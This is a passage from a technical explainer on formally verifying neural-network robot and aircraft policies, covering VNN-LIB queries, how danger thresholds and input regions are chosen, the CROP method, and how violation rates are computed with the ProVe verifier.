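Here *A* and *b* define the formula, and *L* and *U* are the lower and upper margins. The condition involves inputs and outputs together, which the competition's specification language did not support when the benchmark was designed. The benchmark therefore builds part of the rule into the network, as with the score differences. An added connection copies the inputs to the output side, and a linear layer then applies the formula.

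### One robot rule, from English to a query

The standard input language for verifiers is VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file contains the property, and a separate file contains the network in ONNX, a widely used exchange format. Translating a rule takes three steps, shown here for "never turn right when an obstacle is close on the right".

Suppose that x₀ is the robot's rightmost laser reading, x₁ to x₁₀ are the other ten readings, and x₁₁ is the direction of the target. The scores for right, left and straight on are y₀, y₁ and y₂, and the highest wins. In intervals and comparisons, the rule is:

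x₀ ∈ [0, 0.05] ∧ x₁, …, x₁₁ ∈ [0, 1] ⇒ y₁ > y₀ or y₂ > y₀

The second step is to negate the condition on the outputs, since the verifier looks for a counterexample. "At least one action beats turning right" fails only if neither of them does:

x₀ ∈ [0, 0.05] ∧ x₁, …, x₁₁ ∈ [0, 1] ∧ y₁ ≤ y₀ ∧ y₂ ≤ y₀

The third step is to write this in VNN-LIB, here in the notation of version 1.0:

```
; obstacle close on the right
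(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 0.05)))

; all other inputs are free
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
; ... the same line for X2 to X10 ...
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X11) (<= X11 1.0)))

; turning right is at least as good as left and straight on
(assert (<= Y1 Y0))
(assert (<= Y2 Y0))
```

The operator comes first, so `(<= Y1 Y0)` means y₁ ≤ y₀. All the assertions must hold at once. If the verifier finds a set of twelve input values that satisfies them, then for that input the robot turns right towards a close obstacle, or turning right ties with another action. If no such set exists, the rule holds throughout the region.

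"Always" rules are written differently. The robot breaks the rule "always go straight when the target is ahead and no obstacle is in view" if either turn scores at least as high as going straight, so the last two lines become `(assert (or (<= Y2 Y0) (<= Y2 Y1)))`. The precondition may also need an "or". If an obstacle counts as close on the right when any of three rays detects it, the input region is a union of three boxes.

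Engineers have to negate the property by hand, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists among the weaknesses of the language. If they forget, the verifier searches for good behaviour and returns a harmless input as its "counterexample". The slip with "never" is even harder to see in a query. The negation of the too-strong formula is "y₁ ≤ y₀ or y₂ ≤ y₀", which differs from the correct query only in having "or" instead of "and". The verifier can then return a situation in which the robot correctly turns left. Engineers can catch both mistakes by running the network on the returned input and checking which action it chooses.

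### What "SAT" means

For the query above, a verdict of "sat" (satisfiable) means that the robot breaks the rule, and "unsat" means that the tool has proved that the robot obeys it. Katz and colleagues used the terms this way in 2017. The competition does too, and Ladner and colleagues describe its specifications as definitions of counterexamples.

Corsi and colleagues (2021) reverse the usual labels. In their paper, SAT means that the network satisfies the rule, whereas in a standard verifier it means that the search found a violation. Their formulas use the same convention, so X_SAT is the part of the region in which the policy behaves safely. Anyone who compares their verdicts with those of a standard verifier has to swap the labels first.

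The same confusion can affect the postcondition. Marzari and colleagues define Y as a set of unsafe outputs, so a policy violates the property if some input produces an output in Y. In their navigation example, however, they set Y to max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which describes the safe outputs. Their explanation makes the intention clear, but a verifier that applied the definition to this example would report a violation whenever the robot avoided the obstacle.

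### What VNN-LIB could not express in 2025

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB was designed with local robustness in mind. Its files grow with the number of inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property with 792 inputs that fits on one line of mathematics but takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. This length is mainly a nuisance, but three other limits prevented engineers from writing some rules at all.

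The first is that constraints had to be linear. A car's braking distance is v²/(2b), where *v* is its speed and *b* its deceleration, so a rule about braking in time multiplies an input by itself. Engineers worked round this by moving the calculation into the network. One competition benchmark, in which a network predicts settings for a power grid, has extra layers that compute sines and cosines because the language had no way to write them. (A tool called Mosaic, which comes up later, checks polynomial rules with the help of verifiers built for linear ones.)

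A query was also limited to one run of one network. Suppose an engineer wants to require that the score for turning right never rises as an obstacle on the right gets closer. This requirement compares two runs of the same policy on different inputs. Engineers usually worked around the limit by merging two copies of the network into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that engineers then verify a different file from the one they deploy. The verifier also can't reuse its analysis of one copy for the other.

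Finally, nothing connected a query to physical units. Engineers think in feet or metres, but most networks receive rescaled numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. The ACAS Xu networks also rescale their outputs, and the conversion, as Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write it out, is approximately:

score = 373.95 × network output + 7.52

The limit of 1,500 in property 1 therefore becomes (1,500 − 7.52) / 373.95, or about 3.99, in the query. If an engineer left it at 1,500, the query would test a limit of about 561,000 on the original scale. The verifier would probably prove the property, but the proof would not show whether the network meets the intended limit.

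### CAISAR and Vehicle

Two higher-level languages address these problems. In both, engineers write the rule as they mean it, with "for all", and a compiler produces the queries.

CAISAR, developed at the French research institute CEA-List, extends a language for verifying ordinary programs. A specification can load several networks, feed the output of one into another, and include the formulas that rescale inputs and outputs. The compiler builds these calculations into a new network that existing verifiers can read. CAISAR can send the same specification to nine tools, so engineers can compare their results.

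The larger network takes longer to check. Alberti and colleagues tested one network for each of the ten ACAS Xu properties, first in rescaled numbers and then in physical units. One verifier, PyRAT, settled six of the ten properties in rescaled numbers but only two in physical units, and ran out of time on the rest. Another, nnenum, gave the same answers in both forms except for three crashes. The Python version of a third, Marabou, reported counterexamples to three properties that should have none, and the team found this error by comparing tools. Properties involving several networks were harder still, and every verifier timed out when the team required two networks to give nearly equal outputs.

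Vehicle focuses on translating the physical problem into terms the network uses. The engineer states the rule in terms of the problem, such as a distance in metres, and supplies the functions that convert it to network inputs and back. The compiler then derives the low-level query. Vehicle can also generate a training objective from the same specification, so engineers can train the network for the rule they later verify. It can pass a proved property to Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to help prove properties of the whole system. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Vehicle connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR does.

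### The current version of VNN-LIB

VNN-LIB 2.0 came out in December 2025 (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*). The assertions in the robot query stay almost the same, but the file must first declare the network's name, its number of inputs and outputs, and the type of number it uses. Because networks are declared explicitly, a query is no longer restricted to a single run. It can refer to several networks, or to the same one twice, and can state that two networks share a structure but have different weights, for example after retraining. It can also constrain values in the hidden layers.

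The language supports products of variables, so the braking rule no longer needs a modified network, but it still lacks sines and cosines. The declared number type addresses rounding. By default, a query is about the floating-point arithmetic that the network runs on. Many verifiers calculate as if the network used exact real numbers. They may do so only if the engineer declares the type `real`, which Roy and colleagues treat as explicitly accepting that rounding may make the result wrong.

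Two of the older difficulties remain in the new version. A verifier still searches for an input that meets all the assertions, so engineers have to negate their rules or use a language that does it for them. They can write a conversion from metres as arithmetic inside an assertion, but they can't declare it once for the whole file, and nothing ensures that it matches the conversion in the robot's software.

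Verifiers have adopted version 2.0 of the format quickly. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the regular track came in both versions, and the tools could read most of the version 2.0 files, falling back on version 1.0 when a file contained something they didn't support. Four benchmarks in the extended track existed only in version 2.0, including a nonlinear cruise-control problem and two sets of ACAS Xu queries, one on monotonicity and the other on networks that share a structure. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 from 2027.

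## How are the danger thresholds and input regions chosen and justified?

The robot query written in VNN-LIB defines an obstacle as "close" when the laser reading is 0.05 or less. A verifier would also accept 0.02 or 0.5, and could correctly prove a rule that makes no physical sense. The reason for choosing a particular threshold has to come from elsewhere, such as a calculation, a measurement, the design of the machine or a record of past accidents.

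### Limits in the published rules

In a worked example, Corsi and colleagues set the drone's limit at 0.07 metres, which they ask the reader to assume is its measured escape distance at top speed. The number is invented, but the reasoning is typical of hand-written rules. The engineer finds the shortest distance from which escape is still possible in the worst case and counts anything nearer as close.

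*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* reports from measurement that a TurtleBot3 moving at maximum speed needs a normalised distance of at least 0.05 to turn and avoid an obstacle in front of it. This distance is a fraction of the longest distance the laser can measure. If the laser's range is 1 metre, 0.05 is 5 centimetres, and if it is 3.5 metres, 0.05 is 17.5 centimetres. An engineer therefore can't copy the number to a robot whose sensor has a different range.

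The 2021 rules against turning a Panda robot arm's joint past its limit need no calculation of speed or braking, because each action turns a joint by a fixed 2 degrees. From the limit, one more step in the wrong direction takes the arm out of its workspace. There are two such rules for each of the six joints. The written description applies each rule when a joint is "close" to its limit, but the formal precondition requires the angle to equal the limit. The two versions match only if a joint always stops a whole number of steps from its limit. A joint that stops 1 degree short could cross the limit in a single step without breaking any rule. Starting the precondition's interval one step before the limit would cover this case.

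In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated surgical arm to lift the fat covering a kidney and expose a tumour underneath. The tip of the instrument moves in half-millimetre steps along three axes. They defined a safe workspace and wrote a rule for each direction in which the tip could leave it. The ribs and spinal column determine the workspace's limits because hitting them could cause severe harm, whereas contact with soft tissue near the tumour doesn't count as a collision. While the instrument approaches the tumour, one of the six directions has no limit because nothing is in the way.

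These limits depend on data collected before the operation, so they are wrong if an organ has moved since. They also simplify the shape of the workspace. Pore and colleagues drew the workspace for the approach as a cylinder, but separate limits on three axes describe a box. If the box just encloses an upright cylinder, about 21 per cent of its cross-section lies in the four corners outside the cylinder, where an instrument would be within every limit but outside the workspace.

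### A stopping distance, worked through

For a robot that can brake, the danger threshold is the distance it needs to stop, plus allowances for its body and its sensor:

d = v · t + v² / (2b) + r + e

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the reaction time, including the wait for the next sensor reading, *b* is the braking deceleration, *r* is the distance from the sensor to the front of the robot, and *e* is the sensor's largest error. For example, a small robot might move at 0.2 metres per second, react in 0.2 seconds and brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. Its sensor might sit 10 centimetres behind its front edge and be wrong by up to 1 centimetre. The robot would travel 4 centimetres before reacting and another 4 while braking. Adding 11 centimetres for the sensor's position and error gives a threshold of 19 centimetres.

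| Situation | Reaction | Braking or turning | Obstacle's own movement | Body and sensor error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking from 0.2 m/s | 4 cm | 4 cm | – | 11 cm | 19 cm |
| Braking from 0.4 m/s | 8 cm | 16 cm | – | 11 cm | 35 cm |
| Turning away at 0.2 m/s without braking | 4 cm | 13 cm | – | 11 cm | 28 cm |
| Braking from 0.2 m/s, obstacle approaching at 0.2 m/s | 4 cm | 4 cm | 12 cm | 11 cm | 31 cm |

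If the laser's range is 3.5 metres, 19 centimetres becomes 0.0543 on the network's scale. The engineer should round this up, for example to 0.055, because rounding down to 0.05 would make the threshold 1.5 centimetres too short.

The TurtleBot3 in the 2021 study can't brake, so its threshold has to be the distance it needs to turn. During a quarter-turn at 0.2 metres per second, the robot moves 13 centimetres closer to a wall straight ahead, a distance equal to the radius of its turning circle. It therefore needs 28 centimetres, almost 50% more than a robot that can brake.

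A wall at the side needs a different calculation. Suppose the robot is driving parallel to a wall on its right, turns right for 0.2 seconds and then left for 0.2 seconds. It ends up parallel to the wall again and only about 1.2 centimetres closer, so just over 12 centimetres of room is enough. If the rule "never turn right" used the 19 centimetres from the braking calculation, it would forbid many turns that the robot could easily undo. However, a robot already heading towards the wall at an angle needs more room, and the angle can't be determined from a single reading on the right. The engineer has to either assume the worst angle or include the neighbouring rays in the precondition.

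If the network receives the speed as an input, the engineer can split the rule by speed so that the top-speed threshold doesn't apply to a slow robot. In the example, 14 centimetres is enough at speeds up to 0.1 metres per second, and 19 centimetres is enough from 0.1 to 0.2. Each range of speeds is a separate box. More boxes follow the braking curve more closely, but each one requires another check.

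### When the obstacle moves

A moving obstacle shortens the gap while the robot reacts and brakes. If it approaches at speed *u*, the threshold grows by:

u · (t + v / b)

The bracketed term is the time until the robot has stopped, which is 0.6 seconds in the example. An obstacle approaching at 0.2 metres per second covers 12 centimetres in that time, which raises the threshold from 19 to 31 centimetres.

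Even then, the larger threshold only ensures that the robot has stopped before the obstacle reaches it. The obstacle may keep coming, so a rule meant to prevent the collision must also leave the robot time to move aside. Because distances alone don't show whether an obstacle is a wall or an approaching cart, the engineer must set the threshold for the fastest obstacle the robot could meet and apply it to walls too.

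Moving obstacles can also come from directions the robot's sensors don't cover. In their work on collecting rules during training, Marzari and colleagues therefore replaced the half-circle of laser rays with 21 rays in a full circle. They also added rules about obstacles behind the robot to the hand-written set used for comparison.

### What a wrong threshold costs

If the threshold is too low, the rule doesn't apply in some dangerous states. Suppose the engineer in the braking example chose 12 centimetres instead of 19. A policy could then drive at full speed until the reading was 13 centimetres, when it would be too late to stop, and still obey the rule. The verifier would prove the property, and its output would not show that the threshold was too low.

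A threshold that is too high causes false alarms and can make a robot useless if engineers enforce it. In a corridor 60 centimetres wide, a robot in the middle measures 30 centimetres on each side. If the two rules about turning used the 31-centimetre threshold for moving obstacles, they would forbid both turns along the entire corridor, including at a bend. Corsi's thesis describes policies that are too cautious in practice and take long detours around obstacles. It illustrates the extreme case with a path that stays so far from an obstacle that the robot never reaches its target.

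The right threshold also depends on what the engineer wants to learn from the check. The collision checks of Amir and colleagues, which the thesis uses, are meant to catch definite mistakes. The robot turns on the spot, so only a forward move can cause a collision, and the precondition places the obstacle so close that one step forward will hit it.

But a policy can pass such a check and still cause a crash. Suppose that the robot in the braking example makes ten decisions per second and moves 2 centimetres per decision. One more step forward is certain to cause a crash only if the reading is 11 centimetres or less, but the robot needs 19 centimetres to stop safely. An engineer can check the rule at both distances, because a violation at 11 centimetres shows that the policy is at fault and compliance at 19 centimetres shows that it starts braking in time.

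### Inputs that the rule leaves free

Inputs that the verbal rule doesn't mention usually keep their full range. For example, the Panda rules apply "whatever" the position of the target and the angles of the other joints. The 2023 rule against driving forward limits only the front laser reading, to between 0 and 0.05.

The target can be left free because its position doesn't affect whether the robot hits the obstacle. Leaving it free also covers the most important cases, such as a target directly behind the obstacle, where the policy has the strongest incentive to drive forward. It is less clear whether the other laser readings should be left free. They don't change what happens if the robot drives forward, but they determine whether it has a better option. Corsi's thesis therefore sets lower limits on them so that the robot has another way to go. It also sets a lower limit on the distance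 to the target, so that the robot has not yet arrived and still has a reason to move.

A precondition can be much narrower than this. Marzari and colleagues illustrate hand-written rules with a robot that has five laser rays. Their example forbids driving forward under these conditions:

- the front reading is between 0 and 0.05;
- the two diagonal readings are between 0.03 and 0.08;
- the two side readings are between 0.95 and 1;
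- the target can be anywhere.

Here the way ahead is blocked and both sides are wide open, so driving forward is clearly a mistake. But each of the five intervals is only 0.05 wide, so the region contains about 3 in 10 million of the possible combinations of readings. A rule that limits only the front ray covers 5 in 100, or 160,000 times as many. Engineers would need a great many narrow regions to cover the same danger.

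Broad regions take longer to check because a verifier such as ProVe has to split them into more pieces. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Corsi and colleagues kept the running time manageable by never splitting regions more finely than the precision of the laser.

In the 2023 study, the team trained policies that lost reward for unsafe decisions in the region around a dangerous state, and compared narrow regions with broad ones. The narrow regions had the same small width for every input, while the broad ones had widths that differed between inputs and let the target be anywhere. Policies trained with the broad regions performed better. According to the paper, this is because the penalty then reflected how the policy behaved for every target position instead of just one. Even the narrow regions gave better results than a penalty for collisions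 alone, which the team takes as encouraging for tasks in which nobody knows enough to set each interval separately. The experiment supports leaving the target free during training, but it can't show that 0.05 or any other threshold is physically correct.

### Sensor readings that cannot occur

A box contains every combination of values within its limits, including some the robot can never observe. In the braking example, the sensor sits 10 centimetres behind the front edge, so a correct front reading below 10 centimetres would mean the obstacle was inside the robot. A precondition covering readings from 0 to 19 centimetres consists mostly of such cases. The engineer can remove them by raising the lower limit to 9 centimetres, which still allows for the sensor error.

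Impossible combinations of inputs are harder to remove when each value is plausible by itself. For example, some combinations of joint angles would make a robot arm pass through itself or through the table it stands on. Target coordinates cause a similar problem. Even if an arm could reach every point in a sphere, about 48 per cent of the smallest cube containing that sphere would be out of reach. An input region that allowed targets anywhere in the cube would therefore include many tasks that nobody would give the arm.

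A proof over a box that includes impossible inputs is still valid, because a policy that obeys the rule on the whole box also obeys it on the part that can occur. But impossible inputs make proofs harder to obtain, because a policy that behaves well in every real situation can still break the rule on readings it will never receive. When a counterexample is found, the engineer should therefore check whether its readings could come from a real scene before concluding that the policy is unsafe.

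Corsi defends broad input regions by arguing that a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles, and therefore get any possible sensor reading. This assumption is reasonable for an unfamiliar building, where a row of thin poles, for example, might produce a strange pattern of near and far readings. But it doesn't justify including readings that the robot's own body makes impossible.

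Preconditions don't have to be boxes. The 2021 paper also gives a more general form, the polytope, which is a region bounded by any set of linear inequalities:

C · x ≤ d

Here *x* is the vector of inputs, and each row of the matrix *C* and the matching entry of *d* define one inequality. An engineer who expects the robot to meet only smooth walls could use such inequalities to limit how far neighbouring readings may differ. This removes implausible patterns from the input region, but if the building contains thin poles, the proof won't cover readings from them that exceed these limits. ProVe works with intervals, so it can't use such a region directly.

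### Dangerous states that no rule covers

A small set of rules may miss some dangers, however carefully engineers choose the thresholds. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* reports that, during training, an average of fewer than one hand-written rule applied to each unsafe state. Since at least one rule applies to every covered state, an average of 0.8, for example, would mean that at least 20 per cent of the unsafe states were not covered. The uncovered share would be larger if several rules applied to some states.

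One possible cause is that the rule against driving forward tests only the middle ray. An obstacle slightly to one side doesn't trigger the rule, even if it is close enough for the robot to hit. Extra rules for the diagonal directions would help, but the designer has to think of them in advance.

The training method fills this gap by adding a rule after each unsafe event, which guarantees at least one rule for every unsafe state the robot has experienced. For a simulated drone whose rules were hard to write by hand, the team used only these automatic rules, with an area of size 0.05.

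### How CROP builds rules from accidents

Marzari and colleagues developed this idea into a method called CROP, short for Collection and Refinement of Online Properties. Besides creating rules from accidents, it combines those that describe similar situations. It runs while the policy is training in a simulator that reports collisions:

1. When the robot collides, CROP looks up the state just before the collision and the action that the robot took there.
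2. It places a small interval below each input value, from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ. These intervals form the precondition, and the postcondition forbids the action.
3. It compares the new rule with stored rules that forbid the same action.
4. If a stored rule is similar, CROP merges the two. Otherwise it stores the new rule separately.

(Read literally, the published pseudocode never stores a first rule, because it adds rules only while going through those already in store. The intention is clear from the text.)

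The interval extends only downwards from the observed value. This makes sense for a laser reading, because the same action is usually at least as dangerous when the obstacle is closer. But a lower value for the target's direction does not indicate greater danger, so the choice is arbitrary there.

Two rules count as different if, for at least one input, one rule's interval lies inside a danger range ψ and the gap between the two intervals is larger than a tolerance β. The paper's example uses a ψ of 0 to 0.09 and a β of 0.1. So two rules stay separate if one describes an obstacle very close to a particular ray and the other has open space there.

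For similar rules, CROP takes the lower of the two lower limits and the higher of the two upper limits for each input. Consider a simplified case with two readings, in which both rules forbid driving forward:

| | Front reading | Left reading |
|---|---|---|
| First collision | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Second collision | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Merged rule | 0.02 to 0.07 | 0.70 to 0.90 |

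The front intervals lie in the danger range but are only 0.01 apart. The left intervals are 0.16 apart, but neither is in the danger range, so the difference doesn't matter. CROP therefore merges the rules. The merged region is 12.5 times as large as the two original regions together, so 92 per cent of it comes from neither collision. Extending the rule this far is plausible here because driving forward is dangerous throughout the region, but it hasn't been confirmed by an accident.

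The designer still has to choose a threshold when using CROP. Deciding that readings up to 0.09 may be dangerous is the same kind of judgement as deciding that 0.05 is close. CROP also assumes that the last action before a collision was the wrong one. The robot in this study can stand still, and some obstacles move. If an obstacle hits the robot while it is waiting, CROP would create a rule against waiting, even if an earlier decision had put the robot in the obstacle's path.

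The team compared CROP with three other training methods in a simulated room that none of the policies had seen before. The figures are averages over ten training runs, with standard deviations:

| Training method | Targets reached | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty based on CROP's rules | 8.8 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.9 |
| Penalty for each collision | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
| Upper limit on collisions | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.1 ± 1.6 |
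| Penalty based on hand-written rules | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 84.9 ± 28.6 |

CROP has the best averages, but its lead over the simple collision penalty is within the spread between runs. The 84.9 collisions with hand-written rules are surprising, and the paper does not explain them. During training with fixed obstacles, the same method had come within 0.09 percentage points of CROP on the team's measure of unsafe decisions. Because the gap is this large in only one test setting, it may have a cause other than the choice of rules.

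The team also ran a verifier on the finished policies, checking them all against the same five hand-written rules. Summed over the five rules, violations were 8 per cent lower for the CROP policies than for the policies trained on hand-written rules when obstacles were fixed, and 9 per cent lower when they moved. The advantage came from the rules about driving forward and the diagonal directions. The policies trained on hand-written rules did slightly better on the rules about turning left and right in both settings.

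The journal article *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure violations during training with little computation. The method estimates the size of the violating region from random samples and gives probabilistic guarantees for the estimate. The paper reports fewer unsafe states than with existing methods on standard benchmarks and in robot navigation. The guarantee covers how accurately the method measures violations of a given rule, not whether the rule has the right limits.

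### Properties inferred from the network itself

Researchers can also extract limits from a trained network without any accidents. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) looks for groups of inputs that a network processes in the same way. The method records which ReLU units are active, then searches for a small part of this pattern that is enough to guarantee the decision.

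Their toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two possible decisions. One unit in its first layer is active when x₁ − x₂ is above 0, and another is inactive when x₁ + x₂ is at most 0. If both conditions hold, the two output scores are:

y₁ = 0.5 · (x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = −0.5 · (x₁ − x₂)

The first score is therefore always higher. The two conditions on the inputs form a precondition that nobody had to write by hand.

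The team applied the method to one of the ACAS Xu networks and proved 3,600 properties of this kind, in about a minute each on average. To make the regions readable, they used linear programming to fit boxes inside them. In one box, where the advisory is "clear of conflict", the intruder is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet away, its direction and the aircraft's speed are limited to ranges, and the other two inputs are fixed. The method can also identify inputs that don't affect the advisory. For one combination of distance and angles, it found that the network gives "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Specialists in the system confirmed that this property, which they had not known about, was valid.

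Their confirmation is essential, because an inferred property describes what the network does, which may not be what it should do. If a network had learned to turn towards nearby intruders, the method could soundly prove that it always does so in some region. The danger may also depend on an input that doesn't affect the network's decision. The 2021 TurtleBot rules instead start with a judgement about which turns are dangerous, and then test whether the network avoids them.

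Inferred limits are still useful as proposals for experts to accept or reject. Corsi's thesis uses a similar idea to compare policies that have already passed the collision checks. The engineer varies the limit on the front sensor and reruns the verifier to find the shortest distance at which a policy will still drive towards an obstacle. This distance serves as a score for how bold the policy is, and comparing it with a calculated physical limit, such as the stopping distance, can show whether the policy is too bold.

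### What aviation certification asks for

European aviation rules for machine learning are still being developed, and the published work covers stability more than rules of conduct. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace completed ForMuLA, a joint project on using formal methods to assure machine-learning systems. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* particularly emphasises neural networks, and slides by Cofer (2023) describe formal methods as an anticipated way to meet some key certification objectives. According to EASA, the project addressed objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model, which are closer to local robustness than to behavioural rules such as "never turn right". Its practical example estimates the remaining useful life of equipment and doesn't control an aircraft, although another EASA project,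 MLEAP, includes ACAS Xu among its test cases. In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would extend the framework to the rules for specific areas of aviation. An industry standard for machine learning on board aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, was also still in development when Kirov described it in a 2026 keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*. Cofer's slides are the most relevant to the choice of input regions, because they treat robustness as a question of how a system responds near the boundary of its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which it is designed. A developer who checks behavioural properties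 would therefore have to justify that outer boundary as well as the danger thresholds inside it.

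## How is a policy scored when it breaks a property on only some inputs?

A broad precondition covers so many situations that almost every trained policy breaks the rule in some of them. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 policies on each of two navigation tasks and selected the best five for each. In Particle World, where an agent crosses a two-dimensional space with obstacles, those five succeeded in 91 to 97 per cent of runs and had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe decisions in all five. None of the hundreds of policies the team analysed was safe on every input.

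The verdict "violated" therefore doesn't help an engineer choose between policies. An ordinary verifier would have returned that verdict for all six aircraft policies in the 2021 study, even though the worst broke the rules on about ten times as much of the region as the best.

### Violation rate and safe rate

The violation rate is the share of the precondition's volume on which the policy breaks the rule, and the safe rate is the share on which it obeys. With *X* for the precondition, *f* for the network and *Y* for the acceptable outputs:

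violation rate = volume of { x ∈ X : f(x) ∉ Y } / volume of X

safe rate = volume of { x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Y } / volume of X

For a box, the volume is the product of the interval widths. The rules for the Panda arm fix one joint exactly at its limit, so that interval has no width and the volume must be computed from the other eight inputs. The two rates add up to 1 if every input has been shown either to satisfy or to violate the property. The violation rate is also the probability that an input drawn uniformly at random from the precondition violates the property (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023, *The #DNN-Verification Problem*).

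The rate depends on the property as well as on the policy. Widening the precondition to include many harmless situations lowers the rate, even though the policy hasn't changed. Rates can therefore be compared between policies checked against the same property, but not between properties. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) introduced the two rates and also averaged them over all the properties of a task. With two properties, an average of 20 per cent can mean 20 per cent on each, or 40 per cent on one and zero on the other.

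### How ProVe computes the rate

ProVe, the verifier from the 2021 paper, works out the rate by cutting the precondition into pieces and settling each one separately:

1. It takes a box of inputs and computes a range for each output score.
2. It compares the ranges. For "never right", the rule holds on the whole box if the highest possible score for turning right is below the lowest possible score of some other action. The policy breaks the rule on the whole box if the lowest possible score for turning right is above the highest possible score of every other action.
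3. If either is the case, ProVe marks the box as proved or violated and sets it aside, adding the size of a violated box to the running total.
4. If the ranges overlap, the box is undecided. ProVe cuts it in half along one input and goes back to the first step with both halves.
5. It stops when nothing is undecided or when the pieces have reached a minimum size, ε.

ProVe first propagates intervals through the network. If an input to a unit lies between *l* and *u*, and its weight *w* is positive, it contributes between *w·l* and *w·u*. If the weight is negative, it contributes between *w·u* and *w·l*. ProVe adds up the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, applies ReLU to both sums, and passes the resulting interval to the next layer.

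Each computed interval contains every value the network can produce, but it is usually too wide. This is because the method treats the units of a layer as if they varied independently, although they all depend on the same inputs. Smaller boxes reduce the error. In an example from Corsi and colleagues, propagating a whole box gives an output range of 6 to 56, while propagating its two halves and joining the results gives 8 to 54. The excess can be far larger. For one network in the 2020 paper, the output varied by only about 0.009 over a region, as estimated from ten million samples, but Neurify, a verifier with a more refined form of propagation, gave a range 11 wide.

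More refined propagation needs fewer cuts, but it is hard to run in parallel. ProVe uses the crude version and makes up for the extra cuts by processing many boxes at once on a graphics processor. Over the 15 standard ACAS Xu properties, ProVe took 1,163 seconds and Neurify took 25,527. Most of the gain came from the slow properties, such as property 2, where the time fell from more than five hours to under six minutes. ProVe was slower on property 11, taking almost six seconds compared with Neurify's half a second, because it first has to load its data into the graphics processor's memory.

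Without the minimum size ε, some boxes would have to be split forever. ε equals the laser's precision for the TurtleBot3 and a single joint step for the Panda arm. Splitting a reading more finely than the sensor can measure would add work without separating any situations that the robot could tell apart.

### A worked example

Take a robot with two distance readings, x_R on the right and x_L on the left, and two actions, right and left. The rule is "never right" when the obstacle on the right is close and the left side is clearer:

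x_R ∈ [0, 0.1] and x_L ∈ [0.1, 1] ⇒ left > right

Suppose the network has learned these scores:

right = 0.3 + x_R

left = 0.1 + x_L

Each score rises with the room on its side, as it should, but the policy has a built-in bias of 0.2 towards turning right. So it goes wrong when the left is only slightly clearer than the right.

Over the whole box, the score for right runs from 0.3 to 0.4 and the score for left from 0.2 to 1.1. The ranges overlap, so the box is undecided. ProVe might first cut it at x_L = 0.55. In the upper half, the score for left is at least 0.65, which beats anything that right can reach, so half of the region is proved. The lower half needs more cuts:

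| Cuts so far | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| x_L = 0.55 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Also x_L = 0.325 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Also x_L = 0.2125 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Also x_L = 0.15625 and 0.26875 | 75% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| Also x_R = 0.05, in the undecided strips | 78.1% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

The cut at 0.2125 does not show any piece to be safe or unsafe, but the next cuts depend on it. After the last row, the violation rate must be between 9.4 per cent (if all the undecided pieces are safe) and 21.9 per cent (if they are all unsafe).

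In this small case, the exact rate is easy to work out. The policy turns right whenever right scores higher than left, which means:

x_L < 0.2 + x_R

For a given x_R, the violating values of x_L run from 0.1 to 0.2 + x_R, a length of 0.1 + x_R. Integrating this length over x_R from 0 to 0.1 gives an area of 0.015. The box has an area of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the violation rate is 0.015 / 0.09 = 1/6, or 16.7 per cent.

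ProVe can get arbitrarily close to 1/6 but can't reach it by cutting alone, because the border between safe and unsafe inputs is a slanted line and the pieces are rectangles, so some always straddle it. With square pieces 0.01 across, roughly 1 to 3 per cent of the region stays undecided, depending on where the cuts fall. The tool then has to count these pieces as safe or unsafe. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes ProVe as over-approximating the unsafe region, which is consistent with counting them as violations. An engineer can avoid this choice by reporting the proved, violated and undecided shares separately.

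The score also depends strongly on the choice of precondition. If the engineer had limited x_L to between 0.1 and 0.4, the violating area would still be 0.015, but the box's area would be only 0.03, so the same policy would have a violation rate of 50 per cent.

### Is the rate an upper bound on the probability of failure?

The violation rate can be lower than the actual probability of failure, as the robot with two readings shows. The 2021 paper is therefore wrong to call the rate an upper bound on that probability. Its evidence is the CartPole policy, which seldom reached its violating states, so the rate overstated how often that policy failed.

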